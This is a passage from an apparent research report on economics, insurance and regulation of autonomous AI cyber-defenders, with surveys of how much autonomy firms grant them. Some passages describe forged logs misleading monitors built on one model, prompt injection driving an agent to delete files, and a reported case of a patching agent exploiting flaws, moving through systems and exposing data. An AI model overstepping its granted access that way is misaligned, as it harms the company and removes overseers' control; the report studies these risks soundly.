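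None of these models includes attackers who respond to protection by choosing another target. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) does. In its model, a well-protected company is less likely to infect others, but it may also divert an attacker to them. When links between companies are weak, this diversion can lead them to spend too much on security, especially when many companies decide separately. But diversion requires an attacker who chooses among targets. The PaperCut campaign attacked hundreds of servers at once, so protecting one probably did little to endanger the rest.

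In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) also argues that companies overspend on private defense to avoid being the most attractive target, and that they underinvest in sharing what they detect because the benefits go mostly to others. His formal results concern one attacker and one defender who both invest in AI, so he doesn't derive either claim from an equilibrium among many defenders. In this model, the attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's tools less effective, so each new defense gives the attacker more reason to invest in getting around it.

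Bono's main result compares how much a little more AI effort helps an attacker with how much it helps a company defending several attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. If the company divides a fixed capacity to analyze signals among ten unconnected surfaces, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times what it would be with one surface. If evidence from each surface fully informs detection on the others, the advantage falls to the one-surface level. With links half as strong, the advantage is about 1.8 times that level.

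This is the best theoretical case here for giving a defender broad access, because an agent can't connect a suspicious email to a strange login without reading both. It supports only read access. Bono takes the strength of the links as given and leaves out the downsides of creating them, including the damage an intruder could do with an agent that reads everything.

### One fault and many customers

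A single product can also expose companies that have no connection to each other. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer and colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance created this risk, because when most computers run the same software, one flaw lets an attacker into most of them. They compared this to a monoculture, a field planted with one crop that a single disease can destroy. Security engineers call a single fault that hits many organizations at once a common-mode failure.

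If companies' AI defenders share a component, many can fail at once even when the average number of failures stays the same. If 100 companies each have a defender with a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, about 10 defenders fail in a typical year, and more than 20 fail in fewer than one year in a thousand. If all 100 rely on the same component and it fails for everyone or no one, the average is still 10 a year, but all 100 fail together about once a decade. At a loss of $1 million each, an insurer covering all 100 companies would have to pay $100 million in that year.

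Böhme and Kataria, in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (2006), separate correlation within a company from correlation across companies. An attack by an employee may damage many systems at one employer without touching any other, while a worm can damage many systems at many companies. Correlation within a company gives it a reason to buy insurance, because its losses come all at once, but correlation across companies makes insurance harder to sell, because the insurer's customers all claim at the same time. A widely sold defender with administrator rights could cause high correlation of both kinds, because its privileges determine how many of a company's systems fail together and its market share affects how many companies have failures at the same time.

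Nagaraj and Lee apply the same reasoning to AI agents built on a shared model. If a company averages the judgments of five AI monitors whose errors are independent, the variance of the error falls to 20% of a single monitor's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 68%, and adding more monitors cannot bring it below 60%. A fifth monitor that reads the same log as the other four adds very little, because an attacker who forges the log misleads all five.

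They add that a common product attracts attackers because the reward for breaking it grows with the number of customers. In one of their numerical examples, a profit-seeking attacker switches from single companies to the shared system once it has about 36 users, and an attacker who cares little about cost switches at about five. The numbers are illustrative, but the direction is plausible. Each new buyer then makes the product a slightly better target, which slightly raises the risk to existing customers even if no failure could spread between them.

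These risks alone don't make a shared product worse overall. A large vendor sees attacks on many customers, which helps it link signals, as Bono favors, and one fix protects them all. Using different products also means that staff must learn and maintain several tools. Companies might get much of the benefit of both approaches by using different defenders that exchange detection data. Narrow permissions would also limit a common-mode failure, even if every company used the same defender. If an agent could only rank patches, a fault in it would produce 100 bad lists, and a person could catch the mistakes before anyone installed anything.

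### Why companies can spend too little and grant too much

The same incentives lead companies to underinvest in security and to grant security tools too much access. To limit an agent's permissions, someone has to find out what it needs, set up separate accounts and fix whatever stops working. The company pays for this work while other companies share the benefit, so it has an incentive to spend less on prevention by granting broad access.

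A second invented example, again in thousands of dollars, shows how this happens. Suppose a company could save 40 by giving its defender administrator rights everywhere. This raises the chance that the defender causes a loss of 1,000 from 5% to 8%, which costs the company 30 on average. It also raises the chance of the same loss at each of two business partners by one percentage point, which costs them 20 in total on average. The company grants the access because it gains 10, even though the three companies together lose 10. Because it doesn't bear its partners' losses, the company may also spend too little on patching and staff.

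Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, suggests further reasons why access grows faster than controls. Redesigning permissions and network boundaries is expensive, business units resist limits that slow their work, and managers struggle to audit what fast-changing AI systems can do. In Choi's model, which covers AI of any kind and not security agents in particular, a company chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. The central assumption is that more capable AI comes with more access because the company's controls haven't caught up.

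Under this assumption, more capable AI can lead a company to use less of it. When spending on defense is worthwhile, the best level of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), where θ is the AI's capability, μ is the organization's readiness to use it, and λ is how costly a breach would be. The productivity gain rises steadily with θ. The security burden rises with the square root of θ, quickly at first and then more slowly, so in high-loss industries the added burden can outweigh the added gain until capability is high enough.

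Choi set λ using IBM's estimates of breach costs, which put health care at twice the global average. As capability rises from 0.5 to 2 on the model's scale, the best level of AI use in health care falls from 1.50 to 1.00. It then rises to 1.68 at a capability of 5. In retail, where breaches cost less, the best level rises throughout, from 2.15 to 4.23.

These deployment levels are best for the company but not for everyone a breach would harm. In Choi's illustration for financial services, outsiders suffer as much damage as the company. The company chooses a deployment level of 1.84, but a regulator who could limit only deployment would set it at 0.26. Choi prefers rules on least privilege and containment to deployment limits because such rules reduce the damage directly. If controls separate the AI's capability from its access, better AI no longer leads a company to reduce deployment.

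The model's main weakness for studying autonomous defenders is that it leaves out AI that improves security, as Choi acknowledges. An autonomous defender might reduce the risk of a breach by more than its access increases it. If so, better AI would encourage wider use even in a hospital. Choi also assumes that attackers don't adapt and models only a single period, so a company can't tighten its controls as it learns.

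### Insurance in theory and in a simulation

Insurance could encourage adoption by covering the losses that autonomous defenders cause, or it could encourage carelessness. Kunreuther and Heal discuss both possibilities. If an insurer can't see how careful its customers are, coverage may weaken their reasons to protect themselves, a problem called moral hazard. Even an insurer that can see this may offer too small a discount to make protection worthwhile. In the original example, protection costs each company 190. An insurer that covers only one company, whose neighbor is unprotected, saves just 180 in expected claims when that company invests, so it wouldn't offer a discount large enough to cover the cost. An insurer that covers both companies could require both to invest and cut each premium by 200.

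*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated economy to test how insurance affects adoption. A small language model made decisions for 300 companies in 11 industries over 100 rounds, which represented 300 days. The companies could buy AI services from four vendors and, in one version of the simulation, insurance from four private insurers with a backstop. To generate losses, the researchers had an AI agent carry out more than 68,000 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, and scored its mistakes.

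The simulation ran three times with insurance and three times without, with the same starting conditions in each pair. At the end, 84.38% of companies with access to insurance had adopted AI, compared with 74.97% of those without. Bankruptcies averaged 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without.

Adoption rose partly because of how the researchers designed the companies. Uninsured losses strengthened a company's memory of harm and paid claims weakened it, and that memory influenced the company's next decision. The researchers also held moral hazard constant, so the simulation couldn't show whether insured companies would give their agents more access or supervise them less. The losses came from separate office tasks, so the simulation didn't test what happens when a security agent used by many companies fails for all of them at once. Whether real insurance policies would reward narrow permissions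 depends on their terms.

### Predictions that data could test

Kunreuther and Heal's model predicts that a company will be more likely to adopt a defender after its business partners do, even if its own risk hasn't changed. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, partners' decisions make no difference. Purchase records for linked companies could help distinguish the two models, but researchers would have to rule out other reasons for adopting together, such as a shared vendor's sales campaign or an attack that frightened the whole industry. A contract rule that forced one partner to adopt would give cleaner evidence than voluntary purchases. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the theory to companies that differ from each other and works out when a change by some of them leads the rest to change too, which could help researchers choose which companies to watch.

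Choi proposes comparing how AI use responds to better models in industries with high and low breach costs. If the theory is right, use should grow more slowly, or even fall, where breaches are expensive and controls are weak. Steady growth there would count against it. Choi knows of no dataset that records how much authority companies give AI systems as the systems become more capable, which makes the comparison difficult.

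Spending data alone probably can't test the 37% bound. Researchers can see what a company spends but not what it expected to lose, and the bound holds only for some relationships between spending and expected loss. The claim that monitors built on one model share blind spots is much easier to check. A laboratory could give identical forged logs to a group of defenders built on the same model and a group built on different models, then measure how often the defenders in each group fail together.

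The most useful missing numbers are the failure rate f and the spread probability s, recorded separately for each level of access. With these numbers, an insurer or regulator could compare the breaches that broad privileges prevent with those they cause, both at the company and among its partners. An insurer could also run an experiment, offering some customers a discount for restricting their agents' permissions and tracking their claims. Large failures are rare, so either approach would need records from many companies or over several years.

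## What insurers and regulators require

Cyber insurance covers part of a company's losses from an attack or serious computer failure, such as lost profits, investigators' fees and damages owed to customers. Insurers therefore have a financial interest in how the companies they insure protect themselves. If insurers demanded very fast patching or containment, companies might buy autonomous defenders just to keep their cover. Regulators could have the same effect by setting legal deadlines.

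### How an insurer can push a control

An insurer's influence starts with the application form. According to HeroDevs' *Cyber Insurance and End-of-Life Software* (2026), forms typically had 20 to 30 yes-or-no questions before 2022 and now have 40 to 60. Insurers also ask for documents to support the answers and scan the applicant's internet-facing systems before agreeing to cover it. HeroDevs sells support for outdated software, so it benefits when insurers are strict. But *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* (Rosanes, 2026) also reports that underwriters, the staff who decide whom to insure and on what terms, now want documented evidence that controls are improving.

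An insurer can also write a control into the policy. Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025) describes policies under which the insurer denies a claim if the customer hasn't patched flaws with a severity score of 8 out of 10 within 30 days. Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer at the insurer Coalition, objected that hackers ever exploit only about 1% to 2% of disclosed flaws. Coalition competes with the insurers that use these exclusions, but the objection is reasonable, because a company that patches by severity score to keep its coverage may leave open a lower-scoring flaw that attackers are already using.

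Insurers can lower premiums for customers with good security or drop those who neglect it. The insurer Chubb alerts policyholders to dangerous flaws it can see on their systems. Ignoring an alert doesn't affect existing cover, but Chubb may decline to renew the policy of a customer that never responds. The harshest option is to contest a claim after an attack, usually by arguing that the company had described its security inaccurately.

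### Chubb's 45-day grace period

Chubb has published unusually detailed terms for unpatched software. Its Neglected Software Exploit Endorsement, an addition to a standard policy, dates from 2021. Chubb's *Widespread Events* (2021) describes a 45-day grace period for patching a publicly cataloged flaw. After that, the policyholder's share of the risk increases at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days.

Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Version 2.2* (2022), a British policy wording, includes the same idea in the main contract. The clock applies to flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database that the customer could have patched or otherwise fixed, and it stops at the "first known date of exploitation". This presumably means the first exploitation in the customer's own incident. Otherwise, a flaw that attackers exploited anywhere in the world within a day of the patch would never leave the grace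 period.

The contract has spaces for three numbers for each band of days. The excess is the amount the customer pays first. Coinsurance is the customer's percentage of what remains. The sublimit is the most Chubb will pay for such losses during the policy. Chubb's published version leaves these numbers blank, so the amounts and percentages below are invented, but the bands are Chubb's. In this example, attackers exploit a flaw and cause a $1 million loss, and the excess is $50,000.

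| Days the patch was available but not installed | Chubb's band | Coinsurance | Sublimit | Chubb pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0–45 days | 0% | $5 million | $950,000 | $50,000 |
| 120 | 91–180 days | 20% | $1 million | $760,000 | $240,000 |
| 400 | Over 365 days | 50% | $250,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |

At 400 days, Chubb's half of the remaining $950,000 would be $475,000, but the sublimit caps its payment at $250,000. Westchester's *Cyber Systemic Risk/Product Update* (2021), a guide for brokers from a Chubb company, explains that only the insurer's payments count toward the sublimit, not the insured company's own share.

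These terms penalize very slow patching, but a company with this endorsement has the same cover whether it patches on day 2 or day 40. The PaperCut mass campaign began about five days after the first patches, so its victims would still have been within the grace period. Forty-five days also leaves plenty of time for a person to test and approve a patch. Chubb seems to have intended this, since its 2021 factsheet lists testing, compatibility and logistics among the legitimate reasons for delay.

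Owners of outdated software face more pressure. Chubb's definition of neglected software includes any product that its developer no longer supports, even if no patch exists. HeroDevs points out that without a patch, there is no date from which to count the days, and suggests that such software may fall into the harshest band immediately. An AI agent that installs patches can't solve this problem, so the owner has to upgrade the software, replace it or pay someone else to maintain it.

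Insurers don't apply these terms to every customer. Chubb may add the endorsement for policyholders with weak patch management, and HeroDevs says named exclusions for unsupported software are relatively uncommon.

The British wording also discourages installing or patching software without testing it. It covers profits lost to a programming error, but excludes errors in installing or patching software unless the customer can show that the program passed tests in an equivalent environment before release. If an agent installed an untested emergency patch on every machine and caused an outage, the company might not be able to claim its lost profits under this heading.

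### Disputes over what a company told its insurer

The best-known dispute over statements about patching is *Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health*. Cottage Health, a hospital group in California, had exposed the records of about 32,500 patients on the internet and settled the resulting lawsuit for $4.125 million. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, funded the settlement and then sued in 2015 to get the money back.

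HeroDevs reports that a self-assessment asked whether the applicant checked for security patches every week and installed them within 30 days, and that the policy required the customer to maintain the controls described in its application and excluded losses if it didn't. The court dismissed the 2015 suit because the policy required the two sides to try mediation first, so it didn't decide whether wrong answers about patching would have justified refusing the claim.

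Two later disputes concerned multi-factor authentication, which requires a second check besides a password. Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy because the customer, International Control Services, had certified that it used this control but had not deployed it as described. Both sides agreed to the cancellation in 2022, and the court declared the policy void from its first day. In the other dispute, ransomware hit the Canadian city of Hamilton in February 2024, before the city had finished introducing multi-factor authentication, and its insurer denied the claim. An outside review found the denial consistent with the policy. Recovery cost the city C$18.3 million.

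Chubb's British policy is more lenient about honest mistakes. If Chubb can prove that a customer deliberately or recklessly misled it, it can cancel the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium. If the mistake was honest and Chubb would only have charged more had it known the truth, it reduces the claim in proportion. A customer that paid $80,000 when the right premium was $100,000 would receive 80% of its claim. If Chubb would not have insured the customer at all, it can still cancel the policy but must return the premium.

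Autonomous defenders could make continuing promises like the one in the Cottage Health policy riskier. Suppose a company promises its insurer that it will install critical patches within seven days, but can do so only with an agent. If the agent later starts breaking machines, the company has a financial reason to leave it running, because switching it off could jeopardize its coverage. The company would be safer promising a pace its staff could keep up without the agent.

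### Whether requirements change behavior

Multi-factor authentication is the best evidence that insurers can get organizations to adopt a security control. The insurance broker Marsh found that the share of yes answers to questions about it had neared 90% to 100%. Insurers began to insist on it after heavy ransomware losses around 2020 and 2021. Its spread was also helped by regulators, who recommended it, and software companies, which made it easier to turn on.

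Companies answer these questions themselves and have a reason to say yes. A company may also honestly answer yes after only a partial rollout like Hamilton's. Once nearly every applicant gives the same answer, the question no longer helps insurers tell careful companies from careless ones. This may be part of why insurers have turned to documents and outside scans.

Academic studies of application forms also suggest that insurers had limited information about their customers' security. In 2017 Daniel Woods and colleagues compared 24 forms from British and American insurers with two standard lists of security controls, and found that the forms covered some controls much better than others. In 2019 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues reported that questionnaires insurers had filed with American state regulators contained little about an applicant's technical infrastructure or its dependence on other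 organizations. Both studies predate the current forms and today's AI agents, and neither measured whether companies changed their behavior in response to the questions.

Some companies ignore even specific warnings. HeroDevs cites Coalition's count of 614 businesses that declined to fix critical problems an assessment had found before their cover began, and then suffered ransomware attacks in 2024. They lost $307 million, about $500,000 each. The count leaves out businesses that fixed the problems and those that ignored them without being attacked, so it can't be used to measure how often such warnings work or how much risk they remove. A company that won't fix a flaw its insurer points out may also be careless in other ways.

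### What insurers ask about detection and containment

Insurers ask about the tools that many autonomous defenders work from. Beazley, for example, asks in its ransomware questionnaire whether the applicant uses endpoint detection and response (EDR) software and how quickly it installs critical patches. Insurers may also ask whether a security team watches for attacks around the clock. A company without enough staff for this can hire an outside managed detection and response (MDR) team.

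A company can answer yes to all these questions if a person approves every containment action, or if its EDR software isolates laptops automatically under fixed rules without an AI agent deciding. Chubb's *Extensive proposal form* asks for the name of the person responsible for data and network security, so a company needs such a person however much of the security work it automates.

No insurer appears to require an autonomous AI agent as a condition of cover. The pressure is indirect, because insurers ask for results that an agent might achieve more cheaply. A small company that has to patch hundreds of machines in 30 days, or respond to alerts at night, may well find an agent attractive. But it can meet the patching deadline with a program that installs patches from an approved list, and the containment requirement with one that can isolate ordinary laptops, without giving either program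 authority over every account and server.

### Falling prices

Insurance prices were still falling in October 2026. Insurers would have a reason to raise them if they expected AI to cause much larger losses soon. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts the decline with warnings from JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, about Anthropic's Mythos model.

Cyber insurance rates began falling well before Mythos. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) summarizes figures from American state regulators showing that US rates fell for the eighth quarter in a row in the first quarter of 2026. Meanwhile, insurers' results worsened. In 2025, claims rose by 20% to 56,323, and the loss ratio, roughly the percentage of premiums that goes toward losses, rose from 48.7 to 53.

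Claims rose by 20%, but the number of policies grew by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. The rise in claims is therefore poor evidence of a growing threat to the average policyholder. The fall in claims per policy doesn't show that attacks became less common, because the new policies may have offered narrower cover or gone to safer companies. The figures also predate the AI-run attacks of August and September 2026.

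Insurers don't agree on how much difference AI has made. *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026) quotes Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer Everest, as saying at a June conference that the industry was in the "same arms race" as before AI. By contrast, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reported in September that the rating agency Moody's was concerned about the gap between prices and threats.

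Falling premiums weaken the claim that insurers are currently forcing companies to automate, because an insurer competing for a customer may lose the sale if it demands too much. Coalition's *Taking Responsibility in the Age of Non-Stop CVEs* argues that exclusions for unpatched flaws are most likely when prices are high and cover is scarce. Falling premiums don't prove that AI attacks are a minor problem, since prices reflect competition as well as risk.

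HeroDevs disagrees, arguing that insurers have moved their restrictions from the price to the policy wording, where customers are less likely to notice them. Both views could be right if insurers compete for most companies while tightening terms for those with old or badly maintained software. The pressure could also return quickly. After ransomware surged, prices rose sharply in 2021 and insurers asked much more of customers. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported in September that US rates might already be nearing their floor because of higher losses.

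### Questions about the agent's own access

Insurers also have reasons to discourage broad access. CyberCube, which analyzes cyber risk for insurers, calls AI agents a new "privileged execution layer". According to Snape, in *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, CyberCube says insurers are watching whether agents have only the permissions they need, whether safeguards apply before an agent does something drastic, such as deleting data, and whether the company using them can see what they do and respond to abnormal behavior. CyberCube was describing insurers' concerns, so these may not yet be standard questions on application forms.

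An August 2026 Reuters report, published by Carrier Management, gives an example that closely fits an autonomous defender. A company gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits a flaw on its own, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. Cyber policies are usually written for a security event such as a break-in, but this example involves no conventional hacker and perhaps no unauthorized access at the start. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla AI, told Reuters that such losses were the harder ones to place. Armilla sells insurance for AI risks, so it benefits if companies worry about gaps in their cyber policies.

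Chubb's British wording shows where such gaps might be. If an attacker used prompt injection to make an agent delete files, the company could probably claim for a malicious act. If the agent misused its access with no attacker involved, the company might rely on the definition of unauthorized use, which includes an "authorised party exceeding authority", but it's unclear whether a program counts as a party. An agent with permission to do almost anything would also have little authority to exceed, so a company would have a better case if it had written down narrow limits for its agent.

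Chubb's policy covers a shutdown that is reasonable and necessary to limit the effects of an attack or certain errors. An agent that isolates servers during a real break-in could meet that test, but in a false alarm there is no attack to limit. The company could try to claim for human error instead, but Chubb's definition requires a loss, alteration or destruction of data, and cutting a server off the network may cause none of these. Chubb wrote these clauses in 2022, and other insurers' definitions differ, so a company should ask its insurer about false alarms before it allows automatic isolation of important servers.

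Chubb also sets separate limits for events that hit many organizations at once. Its 2021 factsheet gives an attack on a managed security service provider as an example. A compromised AI defender with thousands of customers could fall under the same limits. Each customer would then have less cover for a shared failure, which broad privileges make more damaging. Reuters found that parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for losses that a single AI model causes at many companies.

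The insurers that Reuters contacted, though, were mostly clarifying their existing wording rather than adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover as AI risks emerged. Insurers have little claims history from which to price these risks, so they have little data for setting a fair discount for narrow permissions.

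### AI exclusions in liability policies

Many of the broadest AI exclusions apply to liability insurance, which covers what a company owes to others. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, property damage and certain other harms to third parties. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader AI exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors.

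An AI exclusion in one of these policies leaves a company's cyber cover in place. If ransomware gets in through an AI agent, the company can still claim its recovery costs under a cyber policy that covers the attack. The exclusions matter more to a managed service provider that runs agents on its clients' systems. If an agent wipes a client's server, the client may sue the provider for professional negligence, and an AI exclusion could leave the provider to pay the damages itself. Providers that know about the exclusion therefore have a reason to limit what their agents can do.

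### Legal deadlines for patching and reporting

Few laws set deadlines for private companies to install particular patches. The best-known American rule, Binding Operational Directive 22-01, applies to federal civilian agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it in November 2021, requiring those agencies to fix the flaws listed in its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. The directive originally gave agencies two weeks to fix newly cataloged flaws and six months for flaws with identifiers from before 2021, and CISA can set shorter deadlines in urgent cases.

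CISA encourages companies to follow the same catalog but can't use this directive to compel them. The directive is a better guide for an agent than a severity score because it concentrates on flaws that attackers actually use. A two-week deadline would still have been too slow for the PaperCut campaign, but it leaves time for human approval. An agency that can't fix a flaw in time can often take the product off its network.

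The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that make software and connected devices for sale in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The main duties to design secure products and handle flaws properly begin in December 2027. The Act doesn't set a deadline for customers to install the fix.

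The Act can also apply to defenders. If a company sells an autonomous defender as software in the EU and attackers exploit a flaw in it, the maker has to report the flaw on the same schedule. The report could help customers of a widely used defender by getting the authorities involved sooner.

The EU's NIS2 directive, which applies through national laws, requires many medium-sized and large organizations in essential sectors such as energy, transport and health to report significant incidents. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. An AI agent could collect the relevant records and draft the notice for a person to check and send. It would need permission to read logs from the affected systems, but not to change them.

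## What surveys and product releases show about the access being granted

Insurers and regulators leave most companies free to have a person approve each patch and containment action, so how much access AI agents get depends on the companies that buy them and the settings that vendors choose. Far more companies have bought AI security tools than let them act alone. Surveys tend to report a single adoption rate, but a company that buys a tool may never switch it on, may give it read access only, or may give it write access and still approve every action.

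### Slow patching and unused tools

In September 2026 Wakefield Research surveyed 1,300 security leaders for Chainguard, a company that sells hardened open-source software components. All were directors or more senior, and most worked at companies with at least 500 employees. *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 19% said their organization could patch a newly discovered zero-day within a day, and 51% said one to three days. Respondents were probably counting from the patch's release. If their answers are accurate, about 70% of the organizations could have patched PaperCut before the mass campaign, which began four to five days after the patches came out.

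Companies that can patch quickly don't always do so. In the same survey, 54% said their organization knowingly leaves flaws of high or critical severity unpatched at least sometimes. The figure was 66% at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more and 27% at those with less than $250 million (Poireault, 2026, *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*). The main reasons large companies gave were that patching disrupts operations (48%) and that revenue-earning work comes first (46%). Smaller companies more often had trouble testing patches (59%).

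Software that tests patches automatically could help the smaller companies. At many of the larger ones, someone has decided that interrupting operations to patch would cost more than the risk of leaving systems unpatched. An agent that patched without approval would overrule that decision without reducing the cost of the interruption.

Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since 70% of the leaders said it was easy to get a budget for defense against AI-driven threats. But 39% had bought tools they hadn't rolled out, and only 22% rated their tools very effective. Of that 22%, 77% still expected an attacker to exploit a flaw at their organization within a year. Hinton gives the same figure for all respondents, so these leaders seem to have felt no safer than the rest.

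Hinton points out that Chainguard's conclusion, that companies should stop shipping flawed software, is also its sales pitch. The company benefits if patching looks hopeless and if other vendors' tools look disappointing. It has less reason to exaggerate how easily its potential customers can find money, although that answer also helps it.

A second survey on patching has a similar problem. Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations That Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* presents research done with Miggo Security, a vendor. The headline figure refers to incidents involving known flaws. In Chainguard's survey, about four in five organizations couldn't patch a zero-day within a day, so most organizations miss this window, and the headline figure is weak evidence of what slow patching itself does. Large companies may also have more incidents because they have more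 systems to attack.

### Trying a tool and using it every day

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for the vendor Prophet Security. Of those surveyed, 40% ran AI in their SOC, 56% were evaluating or piloting it, and 4% had ruled it out. An adoption rate of 96% would include the 56% still evaluating or piloting AI, whose organizations may not depend on it for anything yet.

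Other surveys show the same gap. BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools* describes a survey of more than 700 security leaders, conducted for the vendor Gurucul. The 87% includes organizations that are only evaluating a tool, and just 31% use one across their core detection and response work.

The SANS Institute, a training company, asked 444 people who work in security operations a more precise question. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 36% said AI or machine learning was a defined part of their SOC's operations, and another 43% used such tools outside any defined workflow. The combined 79% who "use AI" therefore includes teams in which an analyst occasionally asks a chatbot to explain an alert.

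*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) presents a separate SANS survey of 536 practitioners, 39% of whom said their organization used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy. The most common task was analyzing logs. An analyst who pastes logs into a chatbot gives it read access to them, whether or not anyone at the company approved this, so the figures for official deployments probably understate how far read access has spread.

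### How many companies let AI act alone

At least three surveys from late 2025 and 2026 asked about autonomy. The largest is Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), for which AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security leaders and staff in 14 countries.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | 1,540 people, October to November 2025 | "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today" | 14% let AI act independently, including some repairs; 70% require human approval; 13% allow only recommendations |
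| Bromiley | 536 practitioners, published July 2026 | "How would you characterize your AI deployment maturity?" | 7% of AI users chose "fully autonomous", defined as very little oversight |
| Kohgadai | 250 people, published August 2026 | Which actions AI may take | 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically and 13% medium-risk ones too; none allowed full unsupervised autonomy |

The 7% in the SANS survey is a share of the 78% of respondents who were using AI in their security strategy, so it amounts to about 5% of all respondents. Every respondent came from an organization that was adopting AI or planned to, so the share among all organizations is probably lower still.

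The 43% in Kohgadai's survey who let AI take low-risk actions automatically can't be compared directly with Darktrace's 14%. Darktrace's respondents may not have counted some of those actions as acting independently. The surveys also reached different people, so the two figures don't show that autonomy tripled in less than a year.

In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suggests that executives may overestimate how advanced their tools are. Executives may also know about automatic features that analysts rarely see. Most respondents held leadership roles, so if the analysts are right, the overall figure of 14% is too high.

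None of these surveys is fully independent. Darktrace sells AI that isolates and stops attacks. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors for its AI survey, including Microsoft, Google and Swimlane, and sells the training that its reports recommend. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which published the third survey. But vendors of automated tools have a reason to make autonomy look normal, so it is somewhat reassuring that their surveys found so little of it.

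SANS also asked practitioners which decisions they trusted AI to make without human involvement. It found that 49% trusted it to classify threats, 37% to respond to incidents, and only 30% to confirm that a threat was real. The higher figure for response is odd, because responding to an incident without approval depends on first confirming that it is real. Some respondents may have been thinking of harmless responses, such as opening a ticket. Practitioners who trust AI with a decision have also not necessarily given an agent permission to carry it out.

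*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a small study outside security, covers eleven teams in a software organization and shows how much a survey's wording can matter. When one form asked whether the agent could execute actions, 32 of 33 people selected at least one, such as editing files, running commands or opening changes for review. A different form asked about execution and human control together. Of the ten people who answered, one said the agent acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, and two said it couldn't execute actions. The other four were unsure, which is a little worrying as the most common answer. The samples are tiny, but the results are a reason not to read "can take action" as "acts without approval".

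The autonomy questions in the table also don't cover privileges, so the answers can't show how much damage these agents could do. Bromiley notes that agents inherit the permissions of the users and service accounts behind them. In the same survey, 63% of practitioners said that poor visibility into where AI models are used and what they expose was a governance challenge. Many of them may not know what access their agents have.

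### Autonomy in research systems

Researchers have built more autonomous systems for attack than for defense. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and sorted 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems by the authority each was designed to have.

| Level | What the system does | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only recommends | 0 | 5 |
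| 1 | Assists a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Carries out parts of the work, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Works from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

Shahriar and colleagues found that 94% of the offensive systems and 43% of the defensive ones could execute actions autonomously at level 2 or 3. At level 3 alone, the shares were 83% and 14%. Including level 1, which covers assistants that work alongside a person, narrows the gap to 100% and 85.7%. Even when defensive systems can act, developers generally limit them to lower-risk tasks such as handling alerts or following a predefined repair procedure.

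Shahriar and colleagues think that developers restrict defensive systems mainly because mistakes can do serious damage, and only partly because the systems are less capable. If so, defenders could automate more of their work by accepting more risk, without waiting for better models. The comparison between offensive and defensive systems is less useful for judging how far real defenders have fallen behind real attackers, because it covers research systems. Many of the offensive ones run in sandboxes, where crashing a server does almost no harm, while a defensive system that isolates the wrong machine in a working company causes an outage.

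In one of the studies in the review, Singh and colleagues (2025) observed working SOCs and found that staff used language models mostly as assistants rather than as fully autonomous decision-makers. This agrees with the surveys.

### What products do by default

Vendors' documentation is more informative about access than survey answers, because it has to list the permissions an administrator must grant. In the Microsoft and Harness products described earlier, the language-model agents can propose fixes or close alerts, but only attack disruption, an older kind of Microsoft automation, can isolate machines and disable accounts. The newer agents in this small group therefore don't have the strongest permissions. Most of these products come from Microsoft, so other vendors may divide authority differently.

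The defaults also make the survey answers less reliable. A company that has set its machines to Microsoft's semi-automatic level might truthfully say that its AI needs human approval, even though attack disruption could still isolate those machines without it. Some of the 70% in Darktrace's survey who said they require approval may therefore have granted more autonomy than they realize.

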